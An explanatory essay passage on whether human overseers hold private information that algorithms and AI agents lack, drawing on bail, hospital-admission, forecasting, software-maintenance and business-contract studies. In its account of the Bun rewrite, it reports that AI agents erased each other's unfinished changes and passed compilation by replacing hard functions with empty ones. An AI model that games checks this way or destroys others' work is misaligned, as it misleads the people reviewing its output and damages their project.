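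Write X for the nine features, Y for whether the patient turns out to need hospital care, and Ŷ for the doctor's decision, which Alur and colleagues treat as a prediction of Y. If the doctor knows nothing useful beyond the nine features, then

P(Y | X, Ŷ) = P(Y | X).

This is the redundancy condition from the file deletion game, with the doctor's decision as a proxy for what the doctor has observed. The test checks for violations in four steps.

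1. Pair up patients whose nine features match.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two patients' admission decisions but leave their outcomes as they are.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, meaning patients admitted unnecessarily and patients wrongly sent home.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and see how often a shuffle has as few errors as the real decisions.

Suppose Anna and Ben have the same nine features. The doctor admits Anna and sends Ben home. Anna needs an urgent procedure and Ben recovers without one, so both decisions were right. Swapping the decisions would have made both wrong. One such pair proves little, because a doctor who picked one of the two patients at random would be right half the time. But a doctor who was guessing would get all ten of ten such pairs right only once in 1,024 attempts. Pairs in which both patients got the same decision or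 had the same outcome don't affect the count.

Alur and colleagues used records of 3,617 patients from three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. They then tested what would happen if the doctors' decisions were swapped within pairs of similar patients. In the 100 closest pairs, five swaps would have added errors and one would have removed them, a result that a guessing doctor would equal about 6% of the time. In 1,000 pairs, all exact matches, 42 swaps would have added errors and two would have removed them. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the decisions within those pairs did as well as the real decisions.

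Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were therefore informative, mainly because the doctors admitted most patients. In 42 of those 44, the doctors admitted the right patient. No algorithm that uses only the nine features could have done this, because it has to treat both patients in a pair alike.

Anna and Ben are matched slightly less closely than it sounds, because the score groups blood measurements into bands. A doctor may have seen that Anna's haemoglobin was near the bottom of a band and Ben's near the top, but any computer with the lab results would have that information too. Alur and colleagues report similar results when they define the features in other ways. Admission can also influence the outcome. Someone in a hospital bed may receive an urgent procedure that a similar person at home would have managed without, and the doctor would then seem to have foreseen the need for it. This is less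 likely to mislead here because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and because readmissions count against the decision to send someone home. Even so, Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't allow for decisions that affect outcomes.

### How a worse forecaster can know more

The same doctors do not look impressive when one compares their accuracy with that of the score.

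| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were right 55% of the time, compared with 79% for the most accurate cutoff. That cutoff is hard to defend because it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who have a bad outcome, and missing a dangerous bleed is much worse than admitting someone unnecessarily. But a cutoff of 2 would catch nearly as many bad outcomes as the doctors did and send home far more of the patients who don't need a bed. A hospital that looked only at these figures might well automate the decision, although the doctors have information that the score lacks.

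This is possible because accuracy depends on how someone uses all their information, including the information that the algorithm also has and may use better. Alur and colleagues give the example of an expert who sees both a recorded and an unrecorded factor but considers only whether each is favourable, not how large it is.

In a hypothetical shop, daily sales are 10 above average when there is a promotion and 10 below when there isn't. Sales also rise by 1 if the street outside is open and fall by 1 if workmen have dug it up. All four combinations are equally common. The algorithm knows about promotions but not about the street, so it predicts +10 or −10 and is always off by 1. The shopkeeper knows both facts but combines them crudely, adding 1 for each good sign and subtracting 1 for each bad one. She predicts +2, 0 or −2 and is always off by 9. Her average squared error is 81, compared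 with 1 for the algorithm. Even the best possible rescaling of her forecasts would only reduce it to 40.5.

Yet anyone who has both forecasts can predict sales perfectly. If the algorithm's forecast is +10 and the shopkeeper's is 0, the street must be closed, so sales will be 9 above average. Her forecast is therefore valuable alongside the algorithm's, though useless as a replacement for it. She could convey the same information more simply by saying that the street is closed.

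The 90% figure therefore shows that nine in ten bail judges should not have the last word if they keep deciding as they do now, but it is not evidence that they know nothing the algorithm lacks. A system that treated their opinions as evidence might still learn from them, just as the AI in the file deletion game could learn the version number from a refusal without obeying it.

### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

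People who see an algorithm's forecast before making their own could in principle combine it with what they know, but they would have to recognize when they know something the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people instead average the two forecasts, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have useful private information. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

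If the shopkeeper always splits the difference between the algorithm's forecast and her own, she gives hers too little weight when she has information the algorithm lacks and too much when she doesn't. Suppose the algorithm predicts that the shop will sell 100 umbrellas, she predicts 140, and she settles on 120. If she expects 140 because a coach party has just ordered 40 extra umbrellas, and the algorithm's data don't include that order, 120 is too close to the algorithm's forecast. If her 140 is only a guess from the same sales history the algorithm analysed, 120 is too far from its forecast, and her adjustment just adds noise.

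In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. The participants did tend towards constant weighting, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Errors fell by 25% because people could better see when they had something to add. A third experiment reduced errors by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction using only their private information. In the umbrella example, the shopkeeper would start from 100, add 40 for the coach party, and otherwise leave the forecast alone.

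A sign-off could include both remedies. An AI agent that wants to delete a database could list what it has checked, such as access logs and storage costs. An operations manager who notices that the list contains no correspondence has a reason to think about what she has promised people. The system could also ask her what she knows that isn't on the list, instead of asking for her overall opinion. But the experiments concerned forecasts of product demand, which have few relevant inputs. If an agent has read ten thousand messages, a list of its inputs won't help her see what is missing.

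### Counting shared evidence twice

Knowing what evidence an algorithm has used also matters when it agrees with its overseer, because she may take the agreement as confirmation even though both relied on the same evidence.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. A second flag raises it to 83.1% if the two rest on independent evidence. But if both flags come from reading the same blood test in the same way, the chance stays at 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the AI's flag as an independent second opinion will wrongly put it at 83.1%.

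Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the world contains a large number of small cues about some unknown quantity. The human knows some of the cues and the AI knows some, and each reports the average of its own. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has:

λ = (cues known to both) / (cues known to the AI).

The human correctly judges how accurate the AI is, and how accurate she is herself, but treats the two averages as independent. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H for the precision of the human's cues and τ_A for that of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance. The average squared error of a human who double-counts is then

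1/T + 2λτ_A/T², with T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The term 1/T is the error she would have if the two sets of cues really were separate, and the remainder is the extra error caused by their overlap. Her error without the AI would be 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI's error without her is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

Suppose, for example, that τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and that the human already has two thirds of the AI's cues. The formulas then give the following errors for a weak, a medium and a strong AI. The last column is for a human who fully accounts for the overlap.

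| AI's precision | Human's cues that the AI lacks | Human alone | AI alone | Human who double-counts | Human who allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 73% | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.509 | 0.487 |
| 1.0 | 33% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 7% | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The human who double-counts evidence does slightly worse with the weak AI than without it, because the AI adds too little to make up for the double-counting. With the medium AI, she does better than either does alone. With the strong AI, it would be best to leave her out, although she still has a few cues that the AI lacks. A human who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the AI alone, but with the strong AI she would reduce the error only from 0.417 to 0.415.

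Amin and colleagues show that this sequence depends on λ. If less than half of the AI's cues are familiar to the human, its advice always helps her. Above a higher threshold (0.75 in this example), the two together never beat the better of them alone, however capable the AI is. Between these thresholds, as the AI becomes more capable, its advice first makes her decisions worse, then improves them, and finally the AI does better without her. As long as people keep double-counting, a sufficiently capable AI always does better alone.

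In the model, an AI becomes more capable by taking in more cues, not by gaining better foresight. Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays roughly constant as long as the AI draws its cues from the same pool, because it picks up familiar and unfamiliar cues in steady proportions. The human's advantage can still shrink while λ is constant. In the table, λ is two thirds in every row, but the share of her cues that the AI lacks falls from 73% to 7%. However many cues the AI takes in this way, it cannot acquire those outside its pool.

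The model's numbers are illustrative, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real jobs to future work. There is some evidence that professionals make this mistake. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances because the radiologists combined them poorly with their own information. Double-counting may be especially tempting in a sign-off, where the overseer reads the AI's case for an action before forming her own view. If the operations manager thinks a database is unused because she once saw the access log, an AI's recommendation to delete it based on the same log gives her no new evidence.

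### When the algorithm can see the X-ray

The algorithms in both field studies used very few facts. The bail score is a sum of points, and the bleeding score uses nine features. The studies are good evidence that people can hold relevant facts which such scores lack, and that most of the judges used theirs badly. They don't measure how much a judge or doctor would know that a 2026 language model didn't, if the model had read the charge descriptions, the officer's remarks and the clinical notes. Most of the bail judges' extra information was text in a report, which such a model could have read. It could also have learned about a patient's blood thinners if somebody had written them down.

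It is harder to test for private information against an algorithm that takes in more. The swapping test needs patients who look the same to the algorithm. Many patients share the same nine features, but no two have the same X-ray or the same page of notes. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, deal with this by grouping patients whom no model of a given type can usefully tell apart. A set of patients S is α-indistinguishable if

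|Cov( f(X), Y | X in S )| ≤ α

for every model f of that type, which means that within the set, no such model's predictions have more than a very weak relation to the outcomes. If doctors' predictions still go together with outcomes inside the set, the doctors are contributing something that those models don't.

To use the doctor's opinion only where it helps, one can fit a straight line within each of the same groups that predicts the outcome from the doctor's prediction. When predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, this line's average squared error is lower than that of any model of the given type by at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus a small allowance of 2α. If the doctor's predictions are unrelated to outcomes in a group, the line is flat and the doctor's opinion has no influence there. This avoids the constant weighting that people use when they combine the predictions themselves.

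Alur and colleagues tried the method on the diagnosis of atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung, using models that take the patient's chest X-ray as input. The doctors were no more accurate than the models on average, but for nearly 30% of patients, whom the method could identify in advance, human judgement improved on the models' predictions. The doctors' judgement added a good deal even when several models agreed.

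However, this result is weaker evidence of private facts than the swapping test. No algorithm that uses only the nine features can distinguish two patients who share all nine, but a better model may distinguish patients that one type of model can't. As Alur and colleagues point out, the doctor may know something that isn't in the X-ray, or may see a pattern in it that the models failed to learn. A more capable model could learn the pattern without any new facts, but it would need access to whatever else the doctor knows about the patient to make use of that knowledge.

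The doctor could supply some of this in words. Alur and colleagues prove a version of their result in which the human contributes free text, such as clinical notes, instead of a prediction. If a second model learns to make well-calibrated predictions of outcomes from the notes, it can likewise improve on every model that lacks them. The proof does not assume that the doctor makes good decisions, or any decisions.

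## Software maintainers and the unwritten rules of a codebase

A software project consists almost entirely of text, so an AI agent can read the code, the tests and the history of changes, whereas much of what a doctor notices about a patient never reaches the record. If the project's maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, still know better than the agent, they either know something nobody wrote down or understand the written material better. Researchers can also time software work to measure roughly how much familiarity with a project helps.

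### Maintainers, contractors and AI agents on the same tasks

METR, a non-profit research institute, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that this time depends heavily on who does the work. They took five recent issues (written requests to fix or add something) from one of METR's repositories, the shared store for a project's code. METR's staff had to resolve these issues anyway, and outside contractors and three AI models also attempted them.

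Maintainers scored the attempts as if reviewing a colleague's work. A change scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. The table shows the four tasks for which Kwa and colleagues report a contractor's time. The AI columns give average scores over 5 to 12 attempts.

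| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: fix a crash | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8: reweight a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slight variant | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 11: comment ten files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

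The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Issue 11 was the simplest for the maintainers, who needed less than five minutes to write short comments in ten Python files. Kwa and colleagues say the AI models never succeeded at it in 30 runs. But their table lists 31 runs, and GPT-4o averaged 0.02, so one of its attempts probably scored 0.25.

In *AI Can Solve Your Benchmark. Can It Fix Your Codebase?* (Russo, 2026), the software engineering professor Daniel Russo argues that the commenting task depends on knowing which files need comments, what conventions the project follows and how much detail its readers want, none of which the issue states. This explanation is plausible, but Kwa and colleagues don't report what was wrong with the failed attempts. The models may not have known an unwritten convention, or they may have failed to keep track of ten files at once.

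A contractor's extra time is also a poor measure of what an AI lacks. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools and methods, asking questions such as "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" The models had this knowledge but struggled with the wider codebase. On issue 1, the contractor needed 16 times as long as the maintainer, but o1 usually produced a change the maintainers could merge. The issue included a full error message naming the file the program had failed to find. On issue 8, all 15 AI attempts scored 0. Its text was a short heading and one sentence noting that a calculation did not reweight its data, without specifying what the weights should be.

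Four timed comparisons from one repository are a tiny sample, and the models are now old, but the study also contains some evidence about sign-off. Maintainers averaged 3.5 minutes to score an attempt, while contractors averaged 8. Maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 88% to 91%, compared with only 50% to 60% for contractors. People who know a project seem to review changes faster and more consistently. Their agreement doesn't prove that they are right, although maintainers largely decide what counts as acceptable in their own project.

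### What developers said the AI did not know

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each task, developers had a 50% chance of being allowed to use AI, which usually meant the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

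The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025, but the developers' explanations are still relevant. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and judged five likely. One was "implicit repository context", the undocumented knowledge that developers rely on when they design or change code. A developer compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it didn't choose the right place for its edits. Another explained that the model lacked the team's knowledge of what data would pass through the code, so it couldn't recognize that a certain line had to stay because of "this weird case of backwards compatibility". The developer found this kind of information very hard to give to the model.

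The two developers described different problems. An agent can often work out where an edit belongs by looking at where people have put similar code. But if only the team knows what data its users have, even a careful reading of the code won't show the agent why the odd line matters.

The evidence that missing context caused any of the slowdown is weak. Becker and colleagues had only the developers' remarks for this factor, though they had some numbers for others, such as the share of the AI's suggestions that developers accepted (under 44%). They often asked developers targeted questions, which may have influenced the answers, and they call their analysis of causes speculative. Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, guessed in a reply quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that no single factor explained the result.

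AI slowed developers down more on kinds of tasks they knew well. This may be because they knew things the AI didn't, but it would also happen if the AI knew everything they did, since someone who already knows what to type gains little from help. In one case, the AI knew part of the project better than its developer did, finding a testing function that the developer "didn't even know existed".

### Probably faster by 2026

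In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on task time.

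METR believes AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants worked on something else while their agents ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task took.

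The missing developers and tasks are probably those for which AI helps most, so the true speedup may be larger. Even a reliable speedup wouldn't show that agents had learned the unwritten rules, because it could also come from agents working faster or making fewer ordinary mistakes. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, which may have fewer unwritten rules.

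### Code that passes the tests and still gets rejected

Asking maintainers to review an AI's work is a more direct way to find out what they know. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents. A pull request, or PR, is a proposed change that a maintainer can merge or send back. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in which automated tests decide whether a fix works. The maintainers did not know which pull requests came from an AI.

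METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although on average they rated them 90% of the way to being ready. The issues were old and the maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks, which may explain some of the refusals. But METR thinks personal taste also played a part. An agent can't learn a project's unwritten rule if the maintainers disagree about what the rule is.

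The maintainers could choose between three main reasons for a rejection, and missing context wasn't one of them.

- **The change doesn't fix the problem, or has bugs.** This is usually plain error.
- **The change breaks other code.** This is also mostly plain error, since the agent could have read the other code. It would be a lack of context if the damage were to users' own programs, which the agent can't see.
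- **The code is poor.** Needlessly long code is bad workmanship. Code that ignores the project's standards may reflect missing context, though a contributors' guide or the surrounding code often shows what those standards are.

Local conventions can therefore explain only some of the rejections. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasizes in its report on the study that many were due to functional errors, not style.

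Even a functional error can result from something the agent had no chance to learn. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which examines flaws in coding benchmarks, points out that issues and pull requests often grow out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. If participants settled a detail partway through the discussion, an agent that sees only the original description may build the wrong thing and appear to have misunderstood the task.

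METR's study suggests that agents can get better at following standards without anyone explaining them. On the same tasks, the change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining quality problems. The agents also had only one attempt, so the experiment left out the usual way human newcomers learn a project's rules, which is to hear what the maintainer dislikes and try again.

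Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, but later models also fail stricter tests. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score in June 2026 on the hardest part of a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, at only 13.4%. Experienced maintainers had written the criteria for what they would merge, so they can put at least some of their standards into words. The low score doesn't show whether the model lacked context or skill.

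### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had troubled the project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and that the translation took 11 days with one engineer in charge. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

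Sumner estimates that three engineers "with full context on the codebase" would have needed about a year. Nobody tested this estimate, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. But there is outside evidence that the result works. In July, Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding tool, although Bun had not yet made a regular release of it.

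This project came only about a year and a half after the agents that couldn't comment ten files. The models had improved greatly, but the Bun agents also had an unusually complete source of context. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that changed Bun's behaviour as little as possible, so the agents could answer almost any question about what a piece of code should do by looking at the Zig original. The line that the developer in the 2025 trial wanted to protect would have been safe here, because an agent copying every line would have kept it without needing to know why it was there.

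Bun's tests were a second record of how the program should behave. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they also worked on the Rust version. They made more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the Rust version only after it passed all of them on six combinations of operating system and processor.

The agents also recovered some knowledge that nobody had written down, because much of what the engineers knew by feel about memory could be worked out from the code. When a program no longer needs a piece of memory, it must free that memory exactly once. Bun's Zig code didn't always make clear when this should happen, and one of the team's methods was, in Sumner's words, to "pay really close attention". Before the translation, agents traced every relevant item of data through the program and proposed how long it had to stay in memory. Other agents checked the proposals for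 mistakes, and the results went into a table that all the agents could use.

Sumner still had to tell the agents some things. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. He also decided to translate everything at once, because an earlier translation had taught him that a gradual approach leaves a lot of temporary code behind. About two minutes after the full translation started, agents that shared a working copy began running commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished changes. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. He also had to correct agents that got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. The problem there was probably poor judgement more than missing information, since few engineers would need to be told that the functions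 should still work.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most arose because code can look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, an agent put a necessary step inside a safety check that Rust, by design, removes from the finished program. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. Both were plain errors, since Rust's removal of such checks is publicly known and the correct number was in the Zig code. Bun's million checks didn't catch either error.

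The agents made 6,778 recorded changes in 11 days, more than 600 a day, so Sumner could not have applied what he knew by approving each one. He read many of the translated files next to the originals, checked that the reviewing agents were finding real discrepancies, and made sure the tests were running. He gave the agents most of his local knowledge through the guide and the instructions, before they wrote the code it affected.

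### What an agent can read and what someone has to tell it

A maintainer's knowledge is redundant, in the sense used for the file deletion game, if it adds nothing for an agent that has read the repository. One can check this for the odd line from the 2025 trial by deleting it and running the tests. If a test fails, the repository already shows that the line is needed, though perhaps not why. If every test passes, and neither the comments nor the change history mentions the line's purpose, an agent tidying the code has good reason to remove it, however good its foresight.

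Existing code is therefore more useful for tasks that preserve what a program does than for tasks that change it. The code is an excellent guide to the program's behaviour, which is why it helped the Bun agents so much, but it doesn't show which parts of that behaviour people rely on and which are accidents nobody would miss. If Bun's developers asked the same agents to remove features no longer worth keeping, the Zig original would help little. The agents would need to know who uses each feature, and what the developers had promised those users or planned for them.

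Conventions are somewhere in between. An agent can infer them from examples, but older code often follows older conventions. If a project adopted a new way of handling errors last month, most of its code still uses the old way. An agent that follows the majority will get it wrong, though a maintainer can correct it in one sentence.

Very little of this knowledge is tacit in Polanyi's strict sense, that people can't put it into words. The developers in the trial could describe the backwards compatibility problem when researchers asked about it, and three hours of conversation produced much of the guide for translating Bun. Some maintainers may sense problems they can't explain, but none of these studies tested whether those feelings are right.

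If maintainers can explain what they know, they can also record it. Researchers call this codification, which means turning what people know into records or model weights that can be copied and used elsewhere. A comment beside the odd-looking line, or a test that fails without it, would protect the line from future agents. Explaining the line to a new colleague would inform only one person, whereas Sumner's guide was available to 64 copies of Claude at once.

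The developer who knew about the odd line had presumably never written a test for it because one hadn't seemed necessary. As with the operations manager's promise, a request for approval could remind the developer of it, but not if the deletion was listed among a thousand other changes. If an agent wants to remove lines whose purpose it couldn't discover, it could help by listing them separately and asking about them.

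Records of this kind also go out of date. Once the last customer with the old data has moved to the new format, the line can be deleted, but the test that protects it will still fail whenever an agent tries to remove it. If the customer mentions the move only in a phone call to the maintainer, the agent will keep a line that nobody needs.

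## Business promises that no document records

Businesspeople sometimes leave understandings unwritten because both sides prefer it that way. An AI agent that handles a company's purchasing could therefore read every order, invoice and contract and still not know everything the company has promised its suppliers.

### Handshakes in Wisconsin

The classic study is *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) by Stewart Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and 17 made machinery. Macaulay warned that this sample might be considerably biased and called his findings preliminary.

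Firms usually agreed clearly on what one would deliver and what the other would pay. They planned less for what would happen if something went wrong, and they seemed to care least about whether a court would enforce the deal. A large packaging manufacturer checked its orders from a sample of days in each year from 1953 to 1956. In each year, between 59.5% and 75% of the orders had no agreed terms and conditions or no binding contract. Yet the firm printed its packaging with the customer's design, so it could not salvage the packaging if the customer backed out.

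Such gaps often arose because the buyer's order form and the seller's acknowledgement had conflicting fine print on the back. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents Macaulay interviewed said this happened frequently, and they usually went ahead anyway. A clerk with 100 to 500 forms to check each day had no time to read the fine print. An AI could compare the forms in seconds, but it would learn little about how the two firms would behave, because they rarely consulted the fine print to settle problems.

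In law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople said they often had to accept cancellations. An AI that knew only the orders and the law would overestimate the cost of cancelling. It could learn a general custom like this from past cancellations, but a promise to one supplier is harder to learn about.

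Macaulay's interviewees had several reasons for keeping their agreements informal. Negotiating over unlikely events takes time and can lose a sale. A detailed contract suggests distrust, and the other side may then do only what it strictly requires. Some businessmen liked vague obligations because they could work out the details once they knew the circumstances. They also had protection besides the contract. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often dealt with each other for five to 25 years, and word got around about firms that behaved badly. Buyers needed their suppliers' goodwill in case of a shortage, such as the one after the Second World War, when sellers rationed goods.

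Big, unusual deals relied more on written terms. More than 100 lawyers produced a 400-page contract for the sale of the Empire State Building. Unwritten understandings probably matter most in routine buying and selling, which a company is also likely to give to an AI agent first.

### Promises that no court could check

Economists call such promises relational contracts. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines these as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. A formal contract needs terms that the parties can specify in advance and that an outsider, such as a judge, can check afterwards. A relational contract can depend on things that only the two parties can observe, or that would cost too much to specify. For example, a buyer can promise to reward a supplier for doing its best in a crisis, and both may know whether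 the supplier did.

Since no court will enforce the promise, each side has to find it worth keeping. In the model of Baker and colleagues, someone who breaks a promise gains an amount b once, but the other side then refuses to make any more informal agreements. Suppose that a party earns D_R a year with the relationship and D_S a year without it, and that the yearly interest rate is r. That party keeps the promise if

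b ≤ (D_R − D_S) / r.

The right-hand side is today's value of everything the party would gain from the relationship in future years.

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, show how little some firms write down, even in international trade. Of 74 Kenyan flower exporters they surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any provision on quantities, quality or delivery schedules. Roses spoil quickly, so a foreign buyer could refuse to pay and claim the roses had arrived in poor condition. The exporter could deny it, and a court would have no good way to tell who was right.

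### A cheaper foundry

Suppose a company that makes pumps buys its castings from a foundry. An AI agent asks the purchasing manager to approve a switch to a rival foundry, whose introductory offer would save €150,000 on next year's order. After that, both foundries would charge the same. The agent doesn't know that the manager phoned the current foundry's owner during a shortage last winter. The owner supplied her before his other customers, and she promised him next year's order in return. If she breaks that promise, he will never put her company first again.

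Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shortage each year, and being first in the queue then saves the company €200,000. The relationship is worth €20,000 a year on average. At an interest rate of 10%, that is worth €200,000 today, which is more than the €150,000 saving, so the manager should refuse. Writing p for the yearly chance of a shortage, L for what priority saves in a shortage, r for the interest rate and S for the saving from switching, the promise reverses the recommendation when

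p × L / r > S.

With these numbers, it does so whenever the chance of a shortage is above 7.5% a year.

A promise therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself. If the understanding also has a 10% chance of lapsing each year, perhaps because the owner sells the foundry, the relationship is worth only €90,000 and switching saves money after all. The formula leaves out what other suppliers would think of the company. It also leaves out the view, which Macaulay found widely accepted, that a firm should honour its commitments in almost all situations.

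Now suppose the agent forecasts shortages perfectly. Its records show that the castings arrived on time last winter, which could be because of an understanding with the foundry or because it happened to have plenty in stock. Suppose 40% of records like these involve an understanding, and switching has no hidden cost in the other 60%. The table shows what the agent recommends at different chances of a shortage, and how much it would gain on average by learning whether there is an understanding.

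| Yearly chance of a shortage | Value of the relationship, if there is an understanding | Best choice if there is an understanding | Agent's recommendation | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €100,000 | Switch | Switch | €0 |
| 10% | €200,000 | Stay | Switch | €20,000 |
| 15% | €300,000 | Stay | Switch | €60,000 |
| 20% | €400,000 | Stay | Stay | €90,000 |

At a 10% risk of shortage, the agent expects to lose 40% of €200,000, or €80,000, by switching, so it recommends taking the €150,000. In 40 out of 100 such cases, this leaves the company €50,000 worse off. The agent can't identify those cases from a better forecast of shortages. If a better model raised the estimated risk to 15%, the agent would still recommend switching, and what the manager knows would be worth three times as much. At 20%, the agent would stay with the foundry, but it would also stay with suppliers who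 had been promised nothing, and miss a saving of €150,000 in 60% of cases.

The manager could tell the agent about the promise, but the agent or her boss would have to take her word for it.

### What a loan officer can't prove to head office

In *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, Stein (2000) calls information "soft" if only the person who produced it can directly verify it. For example, a loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company may conclude that he is honest, prudent and hardworking. The income on a mortgage applicant's tax return is hard information, because anyone at the bank can check it. Stein later wrote that his notion of soft information follows Hayek's idea of local knowledge.

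Soft information in this sense can be easy to put into words. The loan officer can write "He is honest", but so can any officer who wants head office to approve a loan. In Stein's model, managers always want more money for their own projects, so they would describe any project of theirs as good, and their boss learns nothing by asking them.

This may help explain why the larger bank in a merger tends to cut its lending to small businesses. Stein cites evidence that the loans it stops making were, on average, profitable. However, according to *Information* (Liberti and Petersen, 2018), a survey of research on hard and soft information, the evidence is mixed on whether small businesses lose access to credit, because other small banks may step in.

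Liberti and Petersen also describe nineteenth-century American credit bureaus, which collected facts and rumours about firms from local merchants, lawyers and bankers. The bureaus condensed these into two published scores, but subscribers could pay extra to read a detailed report at the bureau's office. The detailed reports predicted business failures better than the scores did, so the scores had lost useful information.

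But the detailed reports, like the reports the bail judges used, were written documents that a language model could have read. The bureaus are therefore weak evidence that people can't pass on what they know in writing.

Two other obstacles remain even if the AI reads well. One is that loan officers, like the operations manager with her database, can't know in advance which facts will matter, and the other is trust. Liberti and Petersen cite Liberti and Mian's 2009 study of a large bank, in which soft information counted for less when more levels of the hierarchy separated the loan officer from the person approving the loan. Personal contact between the two reduced this effect.

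Research on banks also shows a risk in leaving the decision to the person with the soft information. Liberti and Petersen list several studies in which loan officers used their discretion without improving the quality of lending. In one, soft information helped predict which borrowers would default, but the officers' discretionary decisions did not. Similarly, most of the bail judges had extra information and used it badly.

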